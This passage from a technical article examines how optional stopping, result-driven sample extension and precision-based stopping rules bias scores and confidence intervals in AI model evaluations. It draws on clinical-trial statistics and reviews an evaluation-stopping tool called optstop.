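These rates apply only if the evaluator follows the rule. An evaluator who extends at 0.16 might also have extended at 0.25, or might add a third batch if the second falls just short. Reinagel agrees that without a plan made beforehand, nobody can know or prove what the researcher would have done with other data. She therefore rejects unplanned extension when a single test is meant to settle a high-stakes question. For lower-stakes work, she would allow it if the researcher fully discloses the interim sample sizes and p-values and the reason for continuing. Running 200 more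 questions to decide which of two prompts to develop further might qualify. A published claim that B is better than its competitor would be hard to defend on these grounds.

### What happens to the size of the lead

Adding data because of where the result falls also affects the size of the reported lead. Suppose the evaluator hopes that B will win and finds that B leads by X₁ on the first 200 questions. If X₁ is above some value c, the evaluator stops and reports X₁. Otherwise, the evaluator runs another 200 questions, on which B leads by X₂, and reports the average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Let θ be B's true lead and s the standard error of the lead on 200 questions.

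An evaluator who always reported X₁ would be right on average. Extending the sample changes the reported lead by (X₂ − X₁)/2. The second batch's lead averages θ whatever the first result was, so for a given X₁ the average change is (θ − X₁)/2. The evaluator extends the sample only when X₁ is at or below c. Low first results therefore move up towards θ on average, while the highest ones are reported unchanged.

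To find the bias, the evaluator averages (θ − X₁)/2 over all runs, counting it as zero for runs that stop at the first look. If X₁ is normally distributed, this average is

bias = (s/2) × φ((c − θ)/s),

where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. The formula is this simple because the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), so the integral of −zφ(z) from minus infinity up to any point is just φ at that point.

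With a true lead of 3 points and 25% disagreement, the standard error s is 3.53 points, and a measured lead becomes significant at c = 1.96 × 3.53 = 6.92 points. This threshold is (6.92 − 3)/3.53 = 1.11 standard errors above the true lead. The standard normal density at 1.11 is 0.215, so the bias is 3.53/2 × 0.215 = 0.38 points. The average reported lead is therefore about 3.4 points instead of 3.

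This average conceals a large difference between the runs:

| Runs included in the average | Average reported lead (true lead 3 points) |
|---|---|
| Stopped after 200 questions (13% of runs) | 8.7 |
| Continued to 400 questions (87% of runs) | 2.6 |
| All runs, each counted once | 3.4 |
| All runs, weighted by number of questions | 3.0 |
| Only runs with a significant lead for B at either look | 7.3 |

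Averaged over all runs, the bias is at most a fifth of the standard error at the first look, because the normal density never exceeds 0.399. That is 0.7 points in this example, which is small compared with the half-width of 6.9. But a reader who sees only a run that stopped at 200 questions should expect the reported lead to be almost three times too large.

### Clinical trials that stopped early

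*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. It used the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%.

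For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled. The large gaps between stopped trials and the others came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever outcome the trial counted). After adjustment for the number of events, using a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

Berry, Carlin and Connor, two of whom worked for a company that designs adaptive trials, replied in a letter that the estimates had no substantive bias. Scott Berry and Kert Viele later set out the objection on the podcast *In the Interim...*, arguing that bias is an average over all the ways a trial could have ended, so it is a mistake to calculate it only from trials that stopped early for success.

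In the running example, the 400-question runs average 2.6 points, below the true lead, because they exclude the runs with the luckiest first halves. Comparing 8.7 with 2.6 therefore overstates the exaggeration. When Bassler and colleagues included the stopped trials in the comparison group, the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85, so the gap was about half as large. But each stopped trial was then partly compared with itself, which would shrink the gap even if all of it were real. It is also unclear how many of the 424 trials could have stopped early. Only 43% reported having a committee to monitor the data, and half did not report whether they had one.

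The psychologist Felix Schönbrodt, who writes the blog Nicebread, disputes a claim by Bassler and colleagues, among others, in *Optional stopping does not bias parameter estimates (if done correctly)*. He simulated 10,000 studies of lead in a city's tap water, where the true level was 3 and the official safe level was 2.7. Each study began with three samples and added one at a time until the measured lead was significantly below the safe level or the study had 50 samples. About 11% of the studies reached significance, and the average estimate in those studies was 1.42, less than half the true level.

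When Schönbrodt included all 10,000 studies and weighted each by its sample size, the average was 3.00. Studies that stopped early estimated too little lead, and those that went on to 50 samples estimated too much on average. He calls this a conditional bias, meaning that the estimates are wrong on average among studies that ended at a particular point, but not across all studies. He thinks the damage comes from leaving out studies with unwelcome results, which also biases fixed samples. When he kept only the fixed-sample studies with an average below the safe level, their simple mean was 2.46.

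The weighted average is right because it treats every water sample equally, whichever study it came from. The decision to take another sample depends on the earlier measurements, not on the next one, so no measurement is included because of its own value. The same reasoning explains the 3.0 in the table above. If many evaluators ran the two-look rule on A and B and pooled all their questions, the result would on average equal B's true lead.

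Schönbrodt's simulation also shows a bias that does not depend on unpublished studies. When every study was included and counted equally, the average was 2.85, not 3.00. This bias corresponds to the 3.4 points in the A and B example. His claim that optional stopping leaves estimates unbiased is correct for a properly weighted collection of all the results, but the report that an average evaluator publishes has a small bias towards the result that would have ended the study.

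Bassler and colleagues are right that an early stop is a reason to expect an exaggerated effect. *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013) repeats the claim: such trials overestimate the effect on average, perhaps by a lot if they have few events. This claim is compatible with Schönbrodt's result and matters more to most readers of AI evaluations, who usually see one comparison of two models and have no similar runs to average it with. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to explain why a trial stopped before its planned end. It warns that unplanned looks after very few events are likely to catch the data at a random extreme.

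### Small samples filtered by significance

Publishing only significant results can exaggerate a lead in the same way, even without early stopping. Suppose many evaluators each fix the sample at 200 questions, but only those who find a significant lead for B publish it. The published leads will average 8.7 points, the same as in the runs that stopped at the first look, because both groups consist of 200-question samples with a lead above 6.9 points. A sample of that size that showed the true lead of 3 points would not be significant.

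In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin distinguished type M errors, in which a significant result has the wrong magnitude, from type S errors, in which it has the wrong sign. If model A truly trails by 3 points and the evaluation has 200 questions, significant results overstate the size of the difference almost threefold on average, and about one in 50 of them favours A.

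A larger first sample lowers the threshold for significance, so a lead no longer has to be so lucky to pass it. In the next table, the evaluator stops if B is significantly ahead at the first look and otherwise doubles the sample:

| Questions at first look | Chance that B is significantly ahead | Average lead in those runs | Average lead in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 8.7 | 3.38 |
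| 400 | 22% | 6.3 | 3.37 |
| 800 | 40% | 4.7 | 3.34 |
| 2,170 | 80% | 3.4 | 3.15 |

*The true lead is 3 points and the models disagree on 25% of questions. The third column also gives the average significant lead for a fixed sample of that size.*

As the sample grows, the exaggeration among significant results falls quickly. The bias across all runs falls slowly at first, because a larger sample makes early stops less misleading but more common. At 2,170 questions, the sample size the planning formula gave for 80% power, neither is much of a concern.

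Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, found a similar pattern in a million simulated trials, in which half the drugs had no effect and most of the others had a modest one. Trials that stopped early, with a median of 72 events, overestimated the reduction in risk by 14.9 percentage points. When the same kind of trial ran to completion and found a significant benefit, the overestimate was 5.3 points. For large trials that stopped early, with a median of 588 events, it was 2.3 points. The number of events mattered more than whether a trial had stopped early, and it took about 250 events to keep the overestimate below 5 points.

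A stricter threshold at the first look reduces false positives but does little to reduce the overestimate. Liu and Garrison raised their threshold from 2 to 3 standard errors, and the overestimate fell only from 15.7 to 14.5 points. For a fixed true effect, a stricter threshold increases the overestimate in runs that stop early. If the evaluator in the example stopped only when B led by 2.8 standard errors, fewer than 3% of runs would stop at 200 questions, but B's average lead in those runs would be about 11 points. The bias across all runs would shrink to 0.1 points because early stops would be rare.

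Reinagel also defends extension here because it does not make type M or type S errors worse than in a fixed sample. That comparison depends on the size of the fixed sample. If an evaluator checks the result at 200 questions and, if necessary, again at 400, significant leads average 7.3 points, which is better than the 8.7 for a fixed 200 but worse than the 6.3 for a fixed 400. The chance of detecting B's 3-point lead is 27%, compared with 13% for a fixed 200 and 22% for a fixed 400. If the models were equal, the chance of wrongly declaring B better would be 4.2%, compared with 2.5% for either fixed sample.

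A significant result after an extension is somewhat more trustworthy than one from an evaluator who always stops at 200 questions, and less trustworthy than one from an evaluator who committed to 400. With a true lead of 3 points, the two-look rule uses 373 questions on average, only 27 fewer than committing to 400.

### Inflation from choosing among variants

AI evaluators can also inflate a score without adding data, by trying several prompts on the same questions and reporting the best result. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 65% on 200 questions. This gain is due to luck, and it is smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking. In the paper's tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven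 open-weight models, correcting for it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

Running the winning prompt on more questions and pooling the results would reduce this inflation but not remove it, because the lucky scores would still be in the average. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside questions that the search has not used. They repeatedly split these questions into two parts, weighting the shortlisted prompts on one part and scoring them on the other, so that no question is used for both in the same split.

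## Adding data only because the interval is wide

A decision to add data because the interval is wide can still depend indirectly on the score, because the evaluator estimates the width and the score from the same answers. It seems safer than adding data because the interval includes zero. That decision depends directly on one model's measured lead over another, so the evaluator exaggerates the lead on average.

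How much the interval's width depends on the score varies with the kind of data. For n independent results, the covariance between their average and their estimated variance is μ₃/n, where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the true mean. If results fall symmetrically around the mean, μ₃ is zero, and a wide interval doesn't indicate whether the average is too high or too low. For pass-or-fail items with a true score p between 0% and 100%, μ₃ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero only when p is 50%.

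### Continuous scores

Some evaluations score each answer on a continuous scale, such as an average over several grading criteria. If these scores are normally distributed, the sample mean and the sample variance are independent. In *Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules*, Singham and Schruben (2012) use Herbert Robbins's 1959 theorem that the mean at stopping is independent of all the sample variances that led to the stop. Adding data because the interval is wide therefore leaves the estimate unbiased.

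Coverage still falls, because the evaluator stops when the variance happens to look small. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator wants a 90% interval of plus or minus 3 points. If they knew the standard deviation, they would need 31 items. Because they do not know it, they recalculate the interval after every item, starting with the second. If the first two marks are within about 0.95 points of each other, which happens in about 5% of runs, the half-width is already below 3 and the run ends. An interval of plus or minus 3 points around the average of two marks contains the true mean only 33% of the time, so these runs alone lower the overall coverage by about 3 points.

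Singham and Schruben (2009), in *Analysis of Sequential Stopping Rules*, calculated the distribution of stopping times for this case and found the same cluster of very early stops. Coverage improved when they halved the target width. A larger first sample also helps. An evaluator who first checks the width after 20 items will stop there about 9% of the time, and the intervals from those runs cover the true value 82% of the time.

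In 1954, Francis Anscombe reported problems with the coverage of rules that stop data collection once the interval is narrow enough. In 1965, Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved that coverage approaches the stated level as the target width shrinks towards zero. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) gives the same kind of large-sample result for randomised experiments, showing that an experimenter can calculate ordinary intervals during collection and stop once the half-width is below the target. The sample size then depends on chance, as the width does when the sample size is fixed.

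An evaluator cannot tell from large-sample results how small the target has to be. *On the Uniformity of Sequential Procedures* (Carroll, 1977) gives an example in which the standard procedure's coverage does not hold uniformly across a set of distributions, so a target that is tight enough for one kind of score may be too loose for another. In *On Sequential Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for the Mean*, Mukhopadhyay and Datta proposed a different sequential procedure, for which any shortfall in coverage shrinks at least as fast as the square of the half-width.

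Singham and Schruben recommend keeping the target width and raising the confidence level in the stopping rule. For example, an evaluator who wants 95% coverage could stop when a 97% interval is narrow enough. Charles Stein's two-stage method guarantees coverage for normal data by estimating the variance from the first sample alone and using that estimate to set the size of the second.

Checking the interval's width is useful only if the evaluator does not already know the variance. Stein and Wald (1947), in *Sequential Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, proved that when the variance is known, no sequential procedure has a lower worst-case average number of observations than a fixed sample.

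### From 50 items to 200

With pass-or-fail scores, the width of the usual interval depends only on the score and the number of items. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 items and extends to 200 if the half-width exceeds 12 points. The half-width is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/50), where p is the observed score. It is 12.2 points with 37 correct answers (74%) and 11.8 with 38 (76%). The evaluator therefore stops with 38 or more correct answers, or with 12 or fewer, and extends otherwise. For a fairly strong model, the evaluator in effect stops if the score is above 75%.

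Let the true score be exactly 75%. The evaluator stops at 50 items in 51% of runs, and these include all the runs with a lucky start. In the other 49%, three-quarters of the final sample is new, so on average the extension removes three-quarters of the first sample's shortfall. The average shortfall, counting runs above 75% as zero, is 2.46 points. The bias is therefore 0.75 × 2.46, or about 1.8 points:

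| Runs included in the average | Average reported score (true score 75%) |
|---|---|
| Stopped at 50 items (51% of runs) | 79.8% |
| Extended to 200 items (49% of runs) | 73.7% |
| All runs, each counted once | 76.8% |
| All runs, weighted by number of items | 75.0% |

The bias arises the same way as in result-driven extension, even though the evaluator looked only at the width. Its direction differs because it doesn't depend on what the evaluator hopes to find. It pushes scores away from 50%, so a model with a true score of 25% would have an average reported score of 23.2%.

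The bias is large only when the true score is near the point where the decision changes:

| True score | Runs that stop at 50 items | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | 50.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 60.2% |
| 70% | 22% | 71.4% |
| 75% | 51% | 76.8% |
| 80% | 81% | 81.2% |
| 90% | almost all | 90.0% |

This rule affects coverage less than it affects the average score. At a true score of 75%, the usual 95% interval contains the true value in 93.1% of runs under this rule, compared with 94.1% for a fixed sample of 50 and 93.7% for a fixed sample of 200. Coverage is lowest, at 91.1%, in the runs that stop early. If the evaluator keeps the stopping rule but reports a Wilson interval, coverage rises to 95.9%, but the average reported score is still 76.8% because changing the interval does not change the reported score.

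When the true score is 90%, the estimate has almost no bias, but the usual interval covers the true score only 88% of the time. A fixed sample of 50 has the same coverage, so the shortfall comes from the formula rather than the decision to stop. The rule still makes the problem worse in practice, because it accepts the smaller sample for the scores where the formula is least reliable.

The evaluator in this example could have fixed the sample size at 67 items in advance, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25 and so 67 items always give a half-width below 12 points. The rule, by comparison, uses 123 items on average when the true score is 75%. If the evaluator extended only to 67 items instead of 200, the new items would make up a quarter of the sample and the bias would fall to 0.6 points. With a larger first sample, frequent small additions and a tight target, the bias almost disappears.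 For an evaluator who checks after every item, it is roughly (2p − 1)/N, where N is the typical final sample size. At a true score of 75% and a target of ±2.5 points, this is about 0.04 points.

Statisticians have also developed fixed-width rules for pass-or-fail data. Asparouhov (2000), in *Sequential fixed width confidence intervals*, proposed sequential and two-stage procedures that fix both the width and the confidence level while keeping the average sample size close to the smallest possible. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) also chooses the stopping rule based on its coverage. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) criticises an earlier method by Franzén, which assumed that an interval designed for a fixed sample would keep its confidence level if sampling stopped once the interval was narrow enough. An evaluator who runs more items until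 the usual interval reaches a target width, and then reports that interval unchanged, makes the same assumption.

### Comparing two similar models

The bias nearly vanishes when estimating one model's lead over another on shared questions, because the width of the lead's confidence interval depends mainly on how often the models disagree. If the models are equally good, a high number of disagreements gives the evaluator almost no information about which one is ahead. The false-positive rate stays at about 5%, compared with 8.3% for an evaluator who doubles the sample because the lead is not significant.

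When one model is better, the observed lead and its estimated variance are still slightly correlated. For a lead of θ and a disagreement rate of d, the average cubed deviation is θ(1 − 3d + 2θ²). With B's lead of 5 points and 25% disagreement, this gives a correlation of about 0.06. For a single pass-or-fail score of 75%, the correlation between the score and its estimated variance is close to −1. If the evaluator runs 200 questions and doubles the sample whenever the half-width exceeds 6.9 points, the average reported lead is about 0.04 points too low, whereas the result-driven rule could shift it by up to 0.7 points.

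The interval's width is more strongly correlated with the lead when one model wins nearly every disagreement. If the models disagree on 25% of items and one leads by 23 points, the correlation is about 0.7. An evaluator comparing a new model with a much weaker one should therefore treat the width as informative about the lead. But a lead that large is usually obvious from a small sample, and a slight bias in the estimate rarely affects a decision.

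A width rule is also more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one, because the evaluator often does not know in advance how frequently the models will disagree. Planning for 35% disagreement when the true rate is 10% would make the sample about three and a half times as large as necessary. The evaluator can check the width after the first few hundred questions and correct the plan with almost no effect on the error rate.

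### When a model has not succeeded yet

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. It has a 36% chance of failing all of its first 50 attempts. The usual confidence interval would then have zero width, which meets any precision target, so the evaluator would stop and report complete certainty that the model cannot do the task. More attempts make this less likely for a given success rate, but the same problem occurs at lower rates. If the true rate is one in n, n attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, however large n is.

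The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the false certainty. *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means* (2008) builds a fixed-width scheme on it. After n straight failures, the interval's upper limit is the success rate at which n straight failures would have a 2.5% probability. After 50 failures, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, so the evaluator can see that a 2% success rate is still possible.

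The precision target can still end the run too soon. If the evaluator stops once the Clopper–Pearson interval is less than 5 points wide, 72 failures in a row are enough. A model with a true success rate of 1% will produce this result 49% of the time. The reported interval, from 0% to just under 5%, correctly includes 1%, but it is too wide to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero. An evaluator who has to make that distinction needs a tighter target near zero than in the middle of the scale.

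The same false certainty can occur when comparing two models. If they disagree on 10% of questions, they will agree on all of the first 20 about 12% of the time. The estimated variance of the difference between their scores is then zero, although the evaluator knows very little about which model is better. Setting a minimum size for the first sample makes this unlikely.

### Stopping for precision or for a verdict

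Opinion pollsters usually sample until they reach a margin of error such as plus or minus 3 points. They do not keep interviewing until one candidate is significantly ahead, because their estimate of the lead would then be biased. For the same reason, it is better to stop an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough than when the result is significant. This applies to both Bayesian and classical methods.

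Four stopping rules for a series of coin tosses show why. The first is to check after every toss and stop when a significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. The second is to stop when the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses, favours either a fair coin or an unknown bias by more than 3 to 1. The third is to stop when a 95% credible interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside the range from 45% to 55%, which the experimenter regards as practically fair. The fourth is to stop when the credible interval is less than 8 percentage points wide, wherever it lies.

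Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time and the experimenter assumed beforehand that every possible bias was equally likely. An unbroken run of heads can end the series very early under the first three rules:

| Stop when | Heads in a row that end the series | Chance of starting with that run |
|---|---|---|
| the p-value is below 0.05 | 6 | 7.5% |
| the Bayes factor exceeds 3 to 1 | 4 | 17.9% |
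| the credible interval is entirely inside or outside 45–55% | 5 | 11.6% |
| the credible interval is less than 8 points wide | 35 | less than one in a million |

Each of these series contains only heads, so the observed share of heads is 100% instead of 65%. The first three rules correctly identify the coin as biased but overestimate the bias. The Bayes factor can also end the series early in favour of a fair coin. After 7 heads in 14 tosses, it favours a fair coin by slightly more than 3 to 1, although the credible interval still runs from about 27% to 73%.

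The precision rule typically needs about 550 tosses for this coin, and its average estimate is off by about 0.05 points. This small bias remains because the interval's width depends on the score in pass-or-fail data. It is hard to notice when scores are moderate and samples are large enough, but it can matter when the evaluator adds a lot of data at once, as in the 50-to-200 example.

A narrower interval requires more data and does not guarantee an answer. With a fair coin, an interval 8 points wide takes about 600 tosses, and it lies entirely between 45% and 55% in a little under 40% of series. Nearly all the other series are undecided because one end of the interval falls outside that range. An evaluator may then want to choose a narrower target width and continue. That can be reasonable, but the decision to continue now depends on where the first interval fell as well as on its width.

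A more serious objection is that an evaluator can choose the target afterwards. Suppose B leads A by 7 points after 200 questions, with a half-width of 6.9 points. The evaluator stops because the lead is significant, then claims to have wanted a precision of plus or minus 7 points. If the lead had been 5 points, the same evaluator would have run 400 questions, reached a half-width of 4.9 points, and claimed a target of plus or minus 5. The evaluator has followed the result-driven rule, with its false-positive rate of 8.3%, even though both claims look plausible. A width target protects the result only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the data, and others can verify this only from a record made at the time.

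### AISI's optstop

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that uses interval width to decide when to stop evaluations run in Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. By default, as Pilditch explains, it stops when a 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide, or plus or minus 2.5. If the data would take too long to reach this target, a fallback criterion stops the evaluation when a line fitted to the most recent interval widths is nearly flat and is not becoming steeper. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, an evaluation that meets neither criterion runs to its full planned budget.

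The tool applies these criteria at two levels. It can stop repeating a single item once the model's performance on it is clear, and it can stop running a whole group of items, usually one model's attempts at one benchmark. At the group level, it uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each item its own success rate but estimates that rate using results from the other items too. Pilditch cites the stopping rule principle, a disputed claim that inferences from such a model do not depend on why data collection stopped.

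Neither criterion uses a benchmark's pass mark or another model's score, so optstop does not extend a run to reach a particular verdict. It does stop sooner for pass-or-fail scores near 0% or 100%, because their intervals narrow faster. The same link between the score and when the run stops caused the bias in the 50-to-200 example, although frequent checks and a narrow target should keep the bias small here.

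As a safeguard for models that almost never succeed, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the actual width has to fall below 1 point. With a Clopper–Pearson interval, this would raise the number of straight failures needed to stop the run from 72 to 368. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, the chance of the run stopping without a single success would fall from 49% to 2.5%.

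In a test on artificial data with a success rate of about 1%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%, when the true figure was 0.65%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below 10% in this test, but the default is 1%. If the safeguard depends on the estimated rate, the default would not have prevented the early stop, because 2.7% is above the threshold. The default also gives no extra protection for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, even though the paper uses such a model to explain the danger of stopping early. Evaluators looking for rare dangerous successes may want to raise the threshold.

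The tool also needs the items to be in random order. If a benchmark begins with its easy questions, a run that stops early will overstate the model's score and report a narrow interval around it. Inspect can shuffle the items but does not do so by default.

### Agreement with the full run

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. The three pass-or-fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o on GPQA and MMLU. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing benchmark, with different limits on the length of its answers. Eight settings had 200 items and one had 198, with ten runs per item. Pilditch ran every planned trial while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so the shortened evaluation can be compared with the full one on the same answers.

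Optstop would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and by 81% on average. The score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. When Pilditch pooled the nine settings, the estimated effect of stopping early was 0.03 points, with a 97% credible interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. In three of the nine settings, the results taken separately were too uncertain to establish that the shortened and full runs were equivalent within the chosen margin.

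These savings depend on the baseline of ten runs per item. In the medium pass-or-fail setting, optstop would have stopped after 815 trials, still about four runs per item. In Zhou and colleagues' study of LeetCode problems, running each problem that many times was worthwhile only if new problems were very expensive. An evaluator who had planned one or two runs per item could save much less, as Pilditch acknowledges for leaner designs in general.

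The test is good evidence that stopping early would have changed these nine scores very little, but much weaker evidence about coverage, because the full-run score is not the true value. The early and full-run scores come from the same benchmark items and share all the answers collected before the stop. If those items happened to be easy for the model, both scores would be too high and would still agree. Nine settings are also too few to measure coverage. Even if each interval had only an 80% chance of containing its target, all nine would contain theirs about 13% of the time.

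In a further check, each of the nine data sets was replayed 15 times with the items in a different order. For pass-or-fail and continuous scores, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run score in all 90 replays, so the result does not depend on a lucky order of items. But the replays reused the same answers and compared them with the same full-run score, and Pilditch says they are not evidence of coverage in the usual sense.

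The paper also includes a simulation in which the true scores are known, and the intervals there did considerably worse. Pilditch created artificial evaluations with 20, 50 or 100 items of moderately varying difficulty and ten runs per item. For true scores between 10% and 90%, the model's 94% credible intervals contained the true score only about 80% of the time. This range included 375 simulated evaluations, so chance cannot explain a gap that large.

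Early stopping cannot explain the gap either, because the simulation used fixed samples. Pilditch attributes it to small samples, variation between items and the model's indirect estimate of the population average. The simulation's design suggests a more specific cause. Optstop's interval is for the average success rate on the sampled items, but the simulation compared it with the average over the whole pool they came from. The interval therefore includes the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

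The size of the shortfall fits this explanation. With the item difficulties in the simulation and ten runs per item, randomness in the answers and the choice of items each contribute half the variance of the score. An interval that accounts only for randomness in the answers is too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces coverage from 94% to about 82%. Its average width would be 7.1 points, close to the reported 7.0. An interval that included both sources would have been about 10 points wide.

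The narrower interval may be appropriate for an evaluator who only wants to know how a model performs on those particular items. But an interval that meets the default target of plus or minus 2.5 points can overstate how precisely the benchmark measures performance on similar tasks in general. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 200 items, the choice of items alone leaves a 97% interval of plus or minus 4.4 points, even after unlimited repeat runs. Reaching plus or minus 2.5 would take at least 628 items. An evaluator who wants to generalize in this case needs new items, but optstop's interval may become narrow enough to stop without them.

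To measure coverage under the stopping rule, an evaluator would have to repeat the whole procedure many times, stop each run when the tool recommends it, and count how often the interval contains a known true value. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents another early-stopping method for evaluations, reports a test of this kind. It ran each configuration in its main classification experiments with 50 random seeds and checked the interval when its width reached 5 points. For right-or-wrong scores, the 95% intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset. The paper limits this finding to the stopping rule it tested and does not claim that the intervals were correct at every earlier point in the run.

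## Planned interim looks and two-stage samples

An evaluator who decides in advance when to look at the data, and what to do at each look, can extend a run and still know the error rate. In some plans, the evaluator checks only the variance at the early look. In others, the evaluator can see how far one model leads the other but needs stronger evidence to call the difference significant.

### Stein's two-stage procedure

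Charles Stein published a plan of the first kind in 1945. The evaluator runs a first sample of n₀ items, calculates its standard deviation s₀, and sets the total number of items at

N = t²s₀²/h²

rounded up. Here h is the desired half-width and t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom, which is somewhat larger than 1.96 because s₀ is only an estimate. The evaluator then runs the remaining N − n₀ items and reports the average of all N, plus or minus h. If N comes out smaller than n₀, the first sample is enough.

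The average of normally distributed scores is independent of their sample variance, so choosing N from s₀ leaves the final average unbiased, with a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the true standard deviation. The error of the average divided by s₀/√N follows the t distribution exactly, so this ratio lies between −t and t in 95% of runs. Since N is large enough to make ts₀/√N at most h, coverage is at least 95% for any σ. It is slightly above 95% because N is a whole number and the first sample is sometimes larger than necessary.

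In the earlier example of marks with a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator who wanted a 90% interval of plus or minus 3 points needed 31 items if the standard deviation was known. Stein's procedure needs about 34 on average with a first sample of 20, 38 with a first sample of 10, and 51 with a first sample of 5. A very small first sample requires more items in total because the procedure never updates s₀, even though the later items provide more information about the variance.

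The exact guarantee does not hold for pass-or-fail scores, but the procedure is a good approximation for paired comparisons, where the variance is nearly unrelated to the lead. The first 200 questions for models A and B gave a variance of 0.2475. For a half-width of 5 points, the formula gives a total of about 385 questions, only a few more than if the evaluator had known the variance from the start.

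### Checking the variance without seeing the lead

Medical researchers have the same problem when they plan a trial, because the number of patients they need depends on how much outcomes vary. In 1990 Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed using the first part of the trial as an "internal pilot". Researchers estimate the variance from the pilot, recalculate the sample size, and keep the pilot patients in the final analysis.

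They can do this without learning which treatment is ahead. In the blinded version, a statistician calculates the variance of all outcomes together, without treatment labels. A real treatment effect makes this variance slightly too large because it moves the two groups' averages apart. With equal groups and an effect of half a standard deviation, the variance is about 6% too large, so the trial recruits a few more patients than it needs.

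FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US regulator's edition of an international draft guideline, recommends using blinded data for this kind of adjustment and specifying the rule in advance, along with the minimum and maximum sample sizes. The usual analysis may then be acceptable in a reasonably large trial that tests whether one of two treatments is better on a continuous outcome. In a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is at most slightly worse than another, the usual analysis can raise the false-positive rate even with blinding.

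The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates the rules of drug regulators, endorsed the draft E20 guideline on adaptive designs for consultation in June 2025. According to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*, the comments go to the expert group revising the draft. E20 still appears to be a draft as of October 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists a different guideline as newly adopted, and the council's assembly does not meet again until November.

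For two models on shared questions, the equivalent is to count how often they disagree without counting which model won. A script compares the answers and prints only the number of disagreements, which is 50 out of 200 in the running example. The evaluator puts that 25% rate into the planning formula and gets 2,170 questions for 80% power to detect a 3-point lead. With 20 disagreements, the total would have been about 860, and with 70, about 3,050. The estimate is much better than a guess, but it is rough, since a true rate of 25% can easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 19% to 31% in 200 questions.

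This form of blinding has one advantage over the medical one. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, however many disagreements there are. An evaluator who chose the sample size from the number of disagreements alone can therefore test whether B won significantly more than half of them, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

Hiding only the models' names would not keep the evaluator blind. If a report shows that "model X" leads "model Y" by 5 points, the evaluator can still see that the lead is not significant and add questions for that reason. The false-positive rate then rises to 8.3%, the same as for someone who knows the names. The FDA draft likewise treats group results labelled A and B as unblinded. Many evaluation tools display each model's running score by default, so an evaluator who wants to stay blind has to turn this off before the run.

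An evaluator scoring a single model cannot use this method. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), so anyone who knows the variance can narrow the score to two values, such as 25% and 75%, and usually knows which is more plausible.

### Stricter thresholds at each look

*Group-sequential* designs let an evaluator check one model's lead over another at a few planned points and stop early if the lead is clear. At each look, the evaluator divides the lead by its standard error to get a test statistic, z, and compares it with a critical value higher than the usual 1.96. The designer chooses the critical values so that, if the models do not differ, the chance of crossing at least one of them is 5%.

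In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same critical value at every look, which is 2.18 for two equally spaced looks and 2.41 for five. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a high critical value and lowering it at each later look. Their values for two looks are about 2.80 and 1.98, so stopping early requires a very large difference, and the final test is almost the same as an ordinary test with a single look.

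The table applies both to A and B, with a first look at 200 questions and a second at 400:

| Design | Lead needed at 200 | Lead needed at 400 | Chance of detecting a true 5-point lead | Average number of questions if the lead is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 400 | no test | 4.9 | 52% | 400 |
| Pocock | 7.7 | 5.4 | 47% | 355 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 9.8 | 4.9 | 52% | 383 |

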